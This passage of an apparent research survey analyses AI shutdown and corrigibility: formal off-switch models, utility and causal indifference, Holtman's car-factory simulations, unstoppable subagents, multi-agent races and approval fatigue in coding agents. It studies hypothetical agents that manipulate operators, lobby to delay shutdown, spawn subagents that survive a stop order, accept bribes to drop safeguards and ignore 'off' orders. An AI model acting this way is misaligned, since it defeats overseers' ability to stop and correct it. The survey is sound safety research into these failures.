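Agents with utility indifference can fail in a similar way. This design compensates the agent for being shut down, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the order, but it may have other motives for manipulation. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the operator also raises the agent's score on its ordinary task, so the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys every request. Sometimes an operator who would want a shutdown doesn't ask for one, an outcome worth −4. The average result is −1/4, which is worse than shutting down.

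### What the three conditions guarantee

If an agent is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance, the human's expected utility is at least zero. Where carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent stops, so the human gets what stopping is worth. Everywhere else, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Taking all situations together,

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

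where the second inequality is just caution.

Zero is a low threshold, since an agent can meet it by always shutting down. Carey and Everitt show what follows if an agent behaves in a certain way, whatever its reasons. Their conditions therefore apply even to agents that don't maximise anything, and developers can test for them without looking inside the agent. But their result doesn't explain why an agent would meet those conditions, whereas the off-switch theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explains why an agent with certain beliefs would choose to wait.

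The guarantee also takes the human's preferences as fixed. Alex Turner had proposed a further test of whether people are in control, which is whether the agent would get in their way if they wanted something else. In Carey and Everitt's version, an agent is *non-obstructive* for a set of possible changes in what the human wants, and in how the human behaves as a result, if after each change

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]

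so that the human does at least as well with the agent as they would by stopping it. (The conference paper prints a strict inequality, which would make an agent that always shuts down obstructive. Carey corrects it in the thesis.)

The chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask shows why this is a separate test. It works out what users want from their reversed requests, so it gives them 1/2 on average, the same as the respectful chatbot. If users came to care only about being obeyed, with obedience worth +1 and disobedience −1, the chatbot would be worth −1 because it disobeys every request, while stopping it would be worth 0 on average. So it served the users' original wishes without giving them any control.

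Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the human's preferences that preserves vigilance. The proof that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction reuses the argument for the guarantee. Such a change doesn't affect how the agent responds to a given request, so an obedient agent remains obedient. The human remains vigilant by assumption, so they still do at least as well as they would by stopping the agent.

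For the other direction, suppose that in some situation the agent would disobey, or the human would fail to ask for a shutdown they needed. We can then imagine a human for whom that failure is so bad that they do worse with the agent than without it, however rare the situation is. This is why Carey and Everitt require obedience and vigilance to hold with certainty.

The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance, which limits it considerably. A user who enjoys the chatbot's company has no need to ask it to stop, so they count as vigilant without paying any attention. If they later come to dislike it but are slow to notice, the change hasn't preserved vigilance, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem therefore leaves out many of the people an agent could manipulate, because they will not act on a change of mind.

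The theorem also leaves out caution. Non-obstruction compares carrying on with stopping, and the indispensable chatbot can pass because −2 is better than −5. Its user is in control in the sense that they can switch it off at any time, but doing so would bring a serious loss.

### The costs

Ensuring vigilance requires constant supervision, and Carey and Everitt accept that this may be impractical. They consider an alternative, *shutdown alignment*, in which the agent stops whenever stopping would be better for the human, whether or not anyone asks. This needs less supervision but gives up the protection against a change of mind. For example, the chatbot that does the opposite of what people ask is shutdown aligned.

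Under some conditions, a shutdown-aligned agent will also follow the human's requests to stop. The agent must be cautious, control its own shutdown and not shut down in every case. It must also be unsure enough about the human's values that stopping might be the better choice whenever the human has asked it to stop or has failed to be vigilant. Such an agent can be sure of stopping when it should only if it lets the human give an accurate instruction and then follows it. As in the off-switch game, the instruction matters because the agent is uncertain, but here the agent must also avoid corrupting the instruction beforehand.

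A deeper problem is that the definitions of vigilance and caution both contain U, the human's true utility, which the off-switch game assumes nobody can write down. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen objective subject to their three conditions, and prove that it yields a shutdown instructable agent if one exists. But checking vigilance and caution requires U, and a designer who had U could build an agent to maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt raise this objection and say that such an algorithm would not be a satisfactory solution.

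Carey and Everitt defend the definitions as a target for methods that don't need U. To help people stay vigilant, developers could have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, train the agent to explain the consequences of its own plans, or detect lies with interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings. To encourage caution, they could reward actions whose effects are small or reversible. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases because vigilance is so hard to guarantee. Carey writes in the thesis that researchers still need a theory of how to assure vigilance, especially how to give a system an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

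Obedience doesn't depend on U, but it does require a definition of shutdown that the agent can apply. Shutdown is easy to define for a simple program and much harder to define for a system that has passed its work to others.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by requiring less of the agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. The paper acknowledges that such an agent may resist for a while or improperly influence the decision to shut it down. Under this definition, a chatbot that talks its users into staying for another hour passes if it then shuts down.

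### The snapshot defence

Carey and Everitt's model still contains only one request, which they treat as a snapshot of a longer process. In a snapshot of a given step, D₂ is the agent's decision at that step and D₁ is all its earlier decisions. If a chatbot sends 30 messages in a conversation, the conversation becomes 30 shutdown problems. In the last one, D₁ contains the first 29 messages, including any flattery or hint that the user would be lonely without the chatbot.

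The three-move game cannot represent those 29 messages, so the defence doesn't extend to it. A defender of the game could reply that the human's error rate already reflects their effects. If the agent has confused its owner, the owner makes more mistakes, and the game correctly predicts what the agent will do given that error rate.

That reply works for predicting the next move but not for judging who is in control, because the error rate is modeled as a fact about the owner when the agent may have chosen it. If a hotel owner errs half the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1 and booking without asking is worth 2. In the three-move game the assistant therefore books, and anyone can see that it has bypassed the owner.

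Suppose the assistant can speak to the owner before asking. It can describe every hotel so favourably that the owner always agrees. Persuading the owner and then asking is also worth 2, so the assistant prefers it if there is even a tiny penalty for not asking. The assistant now waits for an answer every time and would accept a refusal, which makes it corrigible by the standard of the three-move game, but the owner has no more influence over the bookings than before.

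Whether this harms the owner depends on the assistant's beliefs. If those beliefs are accurate, the owner gets 2 instead of 1. If the owner would like only 20% of these hotels, they lose an average of 6 per booking. The assistant has no motive to do this with an owner who errs only 10% of the time, because asking honestly is then worth 5. So the off-switch game's central lesson still applies at this earlier stage, and an agent that is uncertain and trusts its owner's judgement has a reason not to interfere with it.

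Even in the two-decision model, the snapshot defence brings back the burden of supervision, because thirty snapshots require a human to be vigilant thirty times. From a late snapshot, the human may also learn only that stopping has become harmful, after the decisions that made it harmful. To prevent this, someone has to assess the agent's whole policy in advance or catch the problem in an earlier snapshot, when each step towards dependence may look too small to matter.

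Tests of real systems can also be snapshots. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cuts a recording of an AI agent's work at a chosen point, inserts a request to shut down and records how a model responds. The model being tested may not have produced the recorded work, so the test examines its second decision after a first decision that another model may have made. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. They suggest that future tests let agents influence whether and when the request arrives.

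## Subagents and successors that outlast the switch

A shutdown order may stop an agent without stopping its work. If the hotel assistant has started a second program to handle its bookings, it can accept a refusal and switch itself off while that program goes on booking rooms. The second program is a *subagent*, a separate process that an agent creates or directs. A subagent that replaces its creator or takes over its task is a *successor*. Because subagents can continue the work, the shutdown event in Carey and Everitt's model covers them too.

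The fourth criterion of Soares and colleagues requires that any new agents the agent creates also accept shutdown. This has no meaning in a game where the agent can't create anything. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts the off-switch game and doesn't address this criterion until the model has more than one round.

We can extend the game by letting the assistant choose a helper program before it asks. If a refusal also stops the helper, asking an owner who never errs is worth 6, as before. If the helper ignores refusals, the booking goes ahead whatever the owner answers, and the expected value falls to 2. The assistant therefore has its own reason to prefer a stoppable helper, and would give up as much as 4 to get one. An assistant that is 99% sure of the booking would give up only 0.1, since the stoppable helper is then worth 9.9 and the other 9.8. So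 the off-switch theorem carries over to subagents, but a confident agent would drop the stop mechanism to avoid a very small loss in expected value.

### Why an indifferent agent sees no value in a stop mechanism

Utility indifference works differently, because the agent doesn't treat the order as information about its plan. It has a normal goal and a shutdown goal, and receives compensation if the order comes. Write V_N for what it expects to score on the normal goal if no order comes, and V_S for what it expects to score on the shutdown goal if one does. The compensation is V_N − V_S, so an agent that receives the order ends up with

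V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N

which is also what it gets if no order comes. But V_S has dropped out of the sum, and V_S is where the harm of an unstoppable subagent would have appeared. Until the order arrives, the agent plans as if it never will.

Suppose the hotel assistant can start a helper that is worth 20 to its normal goal, or 19 if the helper includes a stop mechanism. The assistant's shutdown goal gives 0 if everything has stopped and −100 if anything is still running.

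| | Helper with a stop mechanism | Helper without one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if no order comes | 19 | 20 |
| Shutdown goal, if the order comes | 0 | −100 |
| Total under utility indifference | 19 | 20 |
| Total under causal indifference | 19 + 0 = 19 | 20 − 100 = −80 |

The utility-indifferent assistant builds the helper without a stop mechanism, and would do so even to save a penny. When the assistant is ordered to shut down, it does its best to satisfy the shutdown goal, but by then it has no way to stop the helper.

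*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, keeps the shutdown goal in the plan. The agent maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)]

where R^N and R^S are its scores on the normal and shutdown goals, and "do" again means that we set the order by hand. The agent plans for a world in which the order comes and for one in which it doesn't. Because the formula fixes the order in each world, the agent gains nothing by trying to change which of them it will be in. In the example it builds the stoppable helper, and it would do so for any shutdown penalty above 1, the cost of the stop mechanism.

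Carey and Everitt's conditions for the two designs show the same difference. Utility indifference leads to obedience only if the agent will still be able to obey no matter what it did beforehand, which rules out the subagent problem by assumption. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists, and the agent then has a reason to keep that policy available. Neither design makes the agent keep people well informed. In the example from the previous section where manipulating the operator also raised the agent's ordinary score, both kinds of agent manipulate the operator.

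### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tested a utility-indifference design in a simulated car factory. In each time step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining capacity on lobbying. People like petrol cars at first but come to regret them, and at the end of step 6 they press a button that tells the agent to stop making them. A petrol car earns the agent 2 before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Lobbying can make people press the button earlier or later.

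The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly and always picks the best plan, with a discount factor of 0.9. The results therefore show what behavior a given goal rewards, but a trained system might behave differently. Holtman records each run as a string of symbols, with `p` for a step of making petrol cars, `e` for electric cars, `>` for lobbying to delay the button press and `#` for the press.

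Without a correction, the agent obeys the button but lobbies people to delay pressing it. Even when one lobbying action delays the press by only a fifth of a step, the run begins `ppppp>p#eeee`. If lobbying is powerful enough, they never press it during the factory's 25 steps. Holtman then adds a correction function, f_c, which gives the agent V_N − V_S when the button is pressed, where V_S now stands for the value of following the new instructions. The run becomes `pppppp#eeee` however powerful the lobbying is.

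The corrected agent also plans as if the button will never be pressed, although it can predict the exact step in which it will be. In one run, it interrupts production in step 6 to install equipment that would double its output of petrol cars. The button is pressed at the end of that step, so the agent never uses the equipment. In another run, something is going to disable electric car production in step 10. The agent could prevent this in step 3 by giving up one car, but it doesn't, and the factory makes nothing from step 10 onward.

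Holtman's second correction function, g_c, addresses this. It subtracts 10,000 from the agent's normal score in any state where an agent following the post-button instructions could expect to score less than 5. The penalty applies before the button press, so it affects even an agent that ignores the press in its planning. It also doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no motive to lobby. With g_c added, the agent gives up the one car in step 3 and can still make electric cars after the press.

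In the subagent test, the agent can pause in step 3 to build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. One version of the line stops when the main agent sends a signal, the other never stops, and both cost the same to build.

| Agent | Line it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes, for a later press |
| f_c | Either one | No |
| f_c and g_c | Stoppable | No |
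| 0.9 × f_c | Stoppable | A little |

The uncorrected agent chooses the stoppable line because it counts the losses it would suffer after the press. The f_c agent doesn't count them, so it is indifferent between the two lines. If including the stop mechanism had meant making even one fewer car, the f_c agent would presumably have built the unstoppable line, since it wouldn't give up one car to keep electric production going.

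An unstoppable line would make ten petrol cars in every step after the press, losing 20 while the main line earned 10. g_c rules this out because it falls far below the minimum of 5, but g_c doesn't require the agent to do better than that minimum. The agent waits until after the press to send the stop signal, which takes a step to arrive, so the second line makes ten more petrol cars that nobody wants. The uncorrected agent sends the signal a step earlier and avoids this loss.

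The last row of the table is a simpler alternative, in which the agent receives only 90% of the compensation. After a press it then has

V_S + 0.9 × (V_N − V_S) = 0.9 V_N + 0.1 V_S

so what happens after the press has a tenth of the weight. That is enough to make the agent choose the stoppable line. But the press now costs the agent a tenth of the difference between V_N and V_S, and it lobbies twice, delaying the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 8. Any shortfall in the compensation that makes the agent care about the aftermath also gives it some reason to influence the press.

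Successors were less of a problem in these simulations. A successor with a different goal would usually serve the agent's present goal less well, so the agent has a reason to pass on its own goal, including the correction function. It rewrote its goal only when the new version would lead to the same choices. But an outsider can bribe the agent to remove the correction function. In one run, a creature Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offered it free petrol cars to do so. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its successor then lobbied against the button.

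Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change of goal raises the agent's price to 5,006 cars, 5,000 of which only offset the penalty. Holtman warns against setting the penalty too high. An agent with too much to lose would devote many resources to protecting its goal from giant meteorites, and would give in to anyone who threatened to alter it, even if the threat was not very credible.

### The engine builder and the hobby club

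None of these versions prevents every kind of unstoppable subagent. Holtman gives the example of a subagent that builds only petrol engines. The post-button instructions penalise finished petrol cars but not engines, so the agent has no reason to make the engine builder stoppable.

Holtman suggests several remedies. Society could ensure that components with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest to buy. Designers could penalise the agent for any unstoppable subagent it had created, but they would first have to define "subagent", "created" and "stopped" without leaving loopholes. Agents may prefer controllable subagents anyway, because an agent that is unsure what it will need later benefits from being able to redirect them. Holtman's proof of corrigibility relies on this last incentive to meet the fourth criterion.

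That incentive is weaker than the criterion requires, because it only gives the agent a reason to keep control of its subagents for its own purposes. After people press the switch, an agent with full control over the engine builder would still have no reason to stop it on their behalf, because the agent's instructions don't take engines into account.

Defining "stopped" can be hard even when everyone wants to comply. Holtman gives the example of a hobby club that the agent founded and subsidises, whose members enjoy building engines for the agent's cars. After the off-switch is pressed, the agent will probably end the subsidy. It's less clear whether it should disband the club, or stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman proposes separating what belongs to the agent from what belongs to other people, perhaps along the lines of property rights, and requiring the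 agent to stop only its own part. This makes shutdown easier to define, but an agent could then keep a project running by giving it to someone else.

### Requiring every new agent to inherit the constraints

Nayebi requires new agents to inherit their creator's constraints. The design has separate rewards for deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, with the ordinary task ranked last. The rewards are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the multi-round version, the agent can use a *spawn* command to start a new process from given code, model weights or a prompt. Every new process gets the same rewards. It must obey shutdown, leave the switch alone and create only agents that do the same, so an agent can't get around the rule by having a subagent build one that resists shutdown.

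This rule avoids the weakness of utility indifference because it applies whether or not the agent sees any value in a stop mechanism. But the engineers who build the spawn command have to enforce it, and it covers only agents created through that command. An agent that hired an outside service, or persuaded a person to run a script, might create a subagent that the rule didn't cover. The model also assumes that choosing "off" ends the whole game, so the order always reaches every subagent. In a real network, engineers would have to ensure that it did.

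Somebody could also tamper with an agent after its creation and overwrite the inherited rewards. Nayebi asks whether an inspector could examine any such agent and determine whether it will ever break the rules. The answer is no, by reduction to the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Nayebi's proof has three steps:

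1. Take any program P and build an agent that runs P. The agent does nothing else unless P finishes, in which case it takes one forbidden action.
2. This agent breaks the rules at some point if and only if P finishes.
3. An inspector that gave the right verdict on every agent could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible agent, but it doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular agent is safe, especially one they designed to make the proof easy. For example, an agent whose only command is to print the time will never build a subagent. Nayebi concludes that overseers must restrict the kinds of agents they allow, accept statistical assurance, or combine incentives with monitoring and response.

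The task becomes manageable if the inspector looks only at a fixed number of steps. Nayebi argues that a randomised procedure can then check an agent in a reasonable time without seeing its private weights or data, and suggests windows about as long as current safety tests, which run to thousands of tokens. But sampling can't distinguish an agent that never commits a violation from one that does so extremely rarely, such as only when someone enters a particular 20-character password. The check also covers only the fixed window, so a subagent could behave well until the window ends and misbehave afterwards.

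### Putting the rule into the agent's goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) instead alters the agent's goal so that it accepts changes to that goal, including shutdown. An agent might be able to go straight to a target or make a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Going straight is worth 10 to it if it refuses any shutdown order, but only 5 if it obeys, because the order often comes. The detour is worth 9, so a ban on refusing would lead this agent to take the detour.

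Hudson's method scores each route as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting. Going straight and accepting then scores 10.1, while the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent receives the score when it chooses and doesn't consider later rewards, so losing its goal afterwards doesn't lower its score.

To cover subagents and successors, Hudson scores the agent as if it could refuse changes to their goals as well as its own. The agent then has no reason to build disobedient agents to protect its plans. Hudson also penalizes any action that creates an agent without the same property, by more than the difference between the agent's best and worst options. Hudson proves that, under the resulting goal, each generation of agents passes corrigibility on to the next.

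The proof assumes a list of the actions that create disobedient agents. Hudson leaves a full definition for later and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss a lot of delegation, since an agent can often get a subagent by writing instructions for an existing model. Hudson also proves that the method doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody requests a change, but the comparison is with a goal that already includes the penalty. If the best helper available for a job is disobedient, the agent will do the job less well without it, and the theorem doesn't count that loss.

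*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) develops Thornley's idea of agents with no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to be close to ideal in both usefulness and neutrality about length. Whether this neutrality covers subagents depends on when a run ends. If it ends when the agent itself stops, two runs can have the same length even though a subagent keeps working after one of them, and the agent may prefer that run. If it ends only when the last subagent stops, neutrality covers subagents too, but the designers again need to specify what a subagent is. Hudson separately objects that Thornley's agents treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

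The blog post *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that subagents shouldn't be part of the definition of corrigibility. Building a disobedient and dangerous successor would be terrible, but so would starting a nuclear war or steering an asteroid into the Earth, and nobody would call those failures of corrigibility. The post treats all three as failures of *safe exploration*, meaning that the agent did something drastic and irreversible. Designers can address such failures by making the agent's ordinary goal favour outcomes that are easy to undo.

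According to the post, this doesn't work for resistance to shutdown, because a ranking of final outcomes can't straightforwardly express the absence of resistance. Separating the two problems would leave researchers with a smaller but still hard problem, and would remove a main objection to utility indifference.

Holtman's simulation supports part of this. The g_c penalty in the agent's normal goal stopped an otherwise indifferent agent from building the unstoppable line. An agent that ignores the possibility of shutdown can therefore still avoid building unstoppable subagents if its normal goal penalises them.

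The comparison with asteroids works less well for ordinary subagents. A program that keeps booking hotels after its owner tells it to stop is a failure of control, but a minor and reversible one, and a general preference for low impact might not rule it out. That preference wouldn't rule out the engine builder either. A commenter on the post raised a similar problem with manipulation, asking how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated a person in 2032. The reply conceded that the tools for making an AI prefer low-impact, reversible actions don't yet exist.

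### Agents that are corrigible alone but not together

An agent may also stop waiting because of other agents that it didn't create. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and one marketing manager who oversees both agents. Each agent can wait for the manager, scrap its campaign, or launch it without permission, which overrides the manager's switch. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's.

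Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes, following the noisily rational rule with β = 1. The table shows what the first agent expects, then what the second expects.

| First agent | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
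| Acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent prefers to wait if the other is off, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting 0.48. Suppose both start by waiting. The first agent can then raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once it acts, the second does better by acting too, since acting is worth 0.10 and waiting only 0.03. Neither can now gain by changing its own move, and this is the only combination of moves in the table for which that is true. The first agent ends up with −0.10 and the second with 0.10, although each expected about 0.4 when both were waiting.

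Waiting becomes unattractive because if the first agent waits while the second acts, the manager can run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to do harm. If the first agent launches its own campaign, the second campaign gets only 60% of the budget.

The agents in the example are only just willing to wait. For normally distributed beliefs, Agrawal and colleagues show that a single agent waits only if its expected value μ is within σ²/(2β) of zero. Here that means between −0.5 and 0.5, and the agents are at 0.48. They also know that they disagree, and neither changes its mind or talks to the other. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining two actions, including taking the larger or smaller of their values.

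The problem disappears if both actions together are worth the sum of their separate values. Whatever the other agent does then adds the same amount to acting, waiting and switching off, so it can't change which is best. This holds for any number of agents, but even a small difference between the combined value and the sum can change the result. Suppose two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum, and the first agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4. It waits if the other agent is off. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is over the limit, so the first agent acts without asking.

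An earlier version of the paper had a different example, in which two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for human approval, each country gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is stable because neither gains by acting first. Both acting is also stable, since a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. The systems could avoid the bad result by reliably assuring each other that they will wait. Assurances wouldn't be enough in the advertising case, where the first agent prefers to act even when it is sure that the second will wait.

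These failures affect agents whose only reason to wait is that they expect a better outcome from it. In the advertising example, a separate reward of 0.1 for waiting would make both agents wait whatever the other did, because acting never beats waiting by more than about 0.08. Nayebi's separate reward for deferring works this way, provided its weight exceeds anything the agents could gain by acting first.

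## Why an order to stop can fail over many rounds

An owner who turns down one hotel usually still wants the assistant to book another. The off-switch game can't represent this, because the owner can refuse a booking only by switching the assistant off, which ends the game. When the assistant has more bookings to make, it has a reason to interpret "off" as a refusal of only that hotel and keep running.

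Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave describe this problem in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post that drops, in turn, the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking the human carries no penalty. Their agent still shares the human's payoff and is still unsure what the human wants.

An off-switch model can handle many rounds by replacing the agent's single move with a *conditional plan*, which specifies what the agent will do after each possible reply. The original "wait" move is the simplest such plan. Under a longer plan, the agent might ask the human in rounds 1 and 3, shut down if the answer is "off", and shut down in round 4 in any case. The agent can carry out a plan or submit it for approval, so a game of many rounds becomes a single choice among plans.

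The multi-round version also lets the agent skip a round without shutting down. In a one-round game, skipping is the same as switching off, but over many rounds an agent that skips can still act later. "Off" is also an order that the agent can obey or ignore, whereas in the original game pressing the switch always shut the agent down.

### A hundred nights

Suppose the hotel assistant books rooms for a 100-night trip and can use either of two hotel chains, A and B. Each chain is worth +1 or −1 a night to the owner, with equal probability, and its value stays the same throughout the trip. A night without a booking is worth 0. The owner knows both values. On the first night the assistant proposes A, which is worth −1, and the owner answers "off".

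If the assistant obeys, the rest of the trip is worth 0. If it stays on and asks about B the next night, the owner is as likely to allow B as not, and B would then be worth 1 on each of the 99 remaining nights. Staying on is therefore worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, so the assistant ignores the order. Freedman and Gleave conclude that such an agent won't shut down as long as it has other actions to propose.

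A condition of Good's theorem on the value of information helps to explain the change. As Neth notes, the theorem assumes that learning doesn't change the agent's options or preferences. In one round, obeying "off" rules out only the action the owner has just refused. Here it also rules out 99 nights at a chain the owner hasn't been asked about.

The order fails because the owner has only two replies for three messages, so "off" has to mean both "not this hotel" and "stop altogether". The owner could keep an obedient assistant running by approving hotel A, but that would waste a night and teach the assistant that A is good.

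Freedman and Gleave therefore give the human a third reply, "wait", which means "don't do this, but stay on" and is different from the agent's move of the same name. The owner now answers "wait" if A is bad and B is good, and "off" if both are bad. The table gives the value of the whole trip before the assistant has asked anything, for an owner who refuses every bad proposal.

| Replies available | What the assistant does after "off" | Expected value |
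|---|---|---|
| Allow, off | Shuts down | 50 |
| Allow, off | Stays on and asks about B | 74.75 |
| Allow, wait, off | Shuts down | 74.75 |

The 50 comes from the even chance that A is good for all 100 nights. The other 24.75 comes from the one-in-four chance that A is bad and B is good, which leaves 99 good nights. With two replies, the assistant can get the extra 24.75 only by disobeying. If its switch physically stopped it, it would gain up to that amount by disabling the switch before asking its first question. With three replies, it gets the same value while obeying every order.

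### What the third reply requires

The owner has to know more than in the original game. To choose between "wait" and "off", they must know the value of the hotel currently proposed and of everything the assistant might still propose. Those values also mustn't change later in the trip. The assistant must believe that the owner knows all this and never picks the wrong reply.

Even then the incentive to obey is weak. After "off", the assistant expects no value from B, so shutting down and staying on without acting are both worth 0. It has no reason to resist the order or to prefer obeying it. A small penalty for staying on, or a small reward for obeying, would make it prefer to shut down.

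Mistakes by the owner break the tie the other way, in favor of staying on. Suppose the owner confuses "wait" and "off" 10% of the time, so that after hearing "off", the assistant gives B a 10% chance of being good. If the owner would reliably answer a direct question about B, staying on to ask is worth 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. If every later answer also has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the assistant could ask about B on two successive nights and book it only if the owner approved both times. Staying on would still be worth about 7. When questions are free and the trip is long, the third reply makes the assistant obey again only if the owner almost never makes mistakes.

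A milder response to a doubtful order is to ask the owner to confirm it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) studies a robot whose goal is to preserve people's power to get what they want. The robot sometimes asks for confirmation before obeying, in case the command was a mistake. As people make more mistakes, it may ask more often at first. It may then ask less often, because people also become more likely to fail to confirm a command they meant. Confirmation suits an order to book a hotel better than an order to stop, because the agent continues to run for as long as it keeps asking.

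The robot in that paper also lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it. A "wait" reply can distinguish an order to stop temporarily from an order to stop permanently, but that alone doesn't make the agent accept the permanent one.

Users of coding agents already face the same difficulty as the hotel owner, because clicking "deny" can mean that they object to the method or to the aim. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. This is useful when the user objected only to the method, for instance because it would have exposed sensitive data, but it can feel like overreach when the user objected to the aim.

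### Longer plans are harder to judge

Asking the owner to approve a whole plan in advance would reduce the number of questions, but the owner would have to judge much more at once. A ten-round plan with one question per round, which continues after either "allow" or "wait", can unfold in 1,024 ways, not counting those that end in "off". If the owner had an independent 1% chance of misjudging each step, they would get at least one step wrong in about 10% of ten-step plans and 63% of hundred-step plans. Freedman and Gleave expect human error to grow with the plan's length and complexity, which increases the agent's incentive to disregard orders to shut down.

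An agent that learns over many rounds may also come to trust its own judgement more than the human's. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a repeated game in which a human orders an action in each round and a robot decides whether to follow the order. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on. They prove that the best robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot infers the human's preferences from past orders and, in their simulations, becomes less obedient until it follows only the orders that are best. The more error-prone the human, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, although it takes longer to learn.

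Such disobedience helps the human only if the robot's model of them is right. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model omits something the human cares about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant features. They therefore recommend richer models and, for now, erring on the side of obedience.

Freedman and Gleave suggest that the human approve only plans that require the agent to ask permission before every action. The human can check for this requirement without working out what the plan is worth, and can then judge each small action when it comes up. If people judge small actions reliably, the agent again has a reason to obey.

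A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* objected that small actions may be unintelligible. Suppose an AI that understands computer networks better than its user asks permission for each bit it sends. Each choice is extremely simple, but the user has no idea what will follow from it. One of the post's authors shared this concern and added that nobody has a general rule for choosing the right scale. "Make paperclips" may seem like a natural unit of action to a person, but it could equally be part of "construct and operate a paperclip factory" or be divided into robot arm movements.

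Current coding agents produce less extreme versions of this problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and files and finds that uninformative requests for approval contributed to 31 of them. The requests showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

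People also stop reading when they receive many requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Those rates alone don't show that people judge plans better, since most single commands are probably safe and a user may reject a plan over taste. In an experiment the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

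The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Still, the result counts against a remedy that adds more requests. Breaking a plan into smaller steps makes each judgement simpler, but it also removes context and tires the person judging, so the error rate may rise again when the steps get small enough.

### The price of a question

Frequent questions also take up people's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless. Garber and colleagues, whose own model assumes that asking has no downside, credit Freedman and Gleave's post with showing that the main results of the off-switch game depend on this assumption.

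Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth 0.98 and asking an owner who never errs is worth 0.99, so asking gains Δ = 0.01. If the burden of asking outweighs that gain, the agent acts without asking. Over 1,000 separate actions like this, it will take about 10 that the owner would have refused.

The owner may well prefer this. If each question lowers the total value by 0.05, asking 1,000 times lowers it by 50 to prevent a loss of 10. The agent would also ask more readily if more were at stake. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −1, Δ rises to 1, and the agent asks.

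Repetition can also make a question more valuable. Suppose the 1,000 actions are nights at the same hotel chain, so that they are either all good or all bad. One answer then covers every night, and asking is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The agent would give up as much as 10 in value to ask the first question, and would never need to ask again. A long series of decisions goes unchecked when the decisions are small and unrelated.

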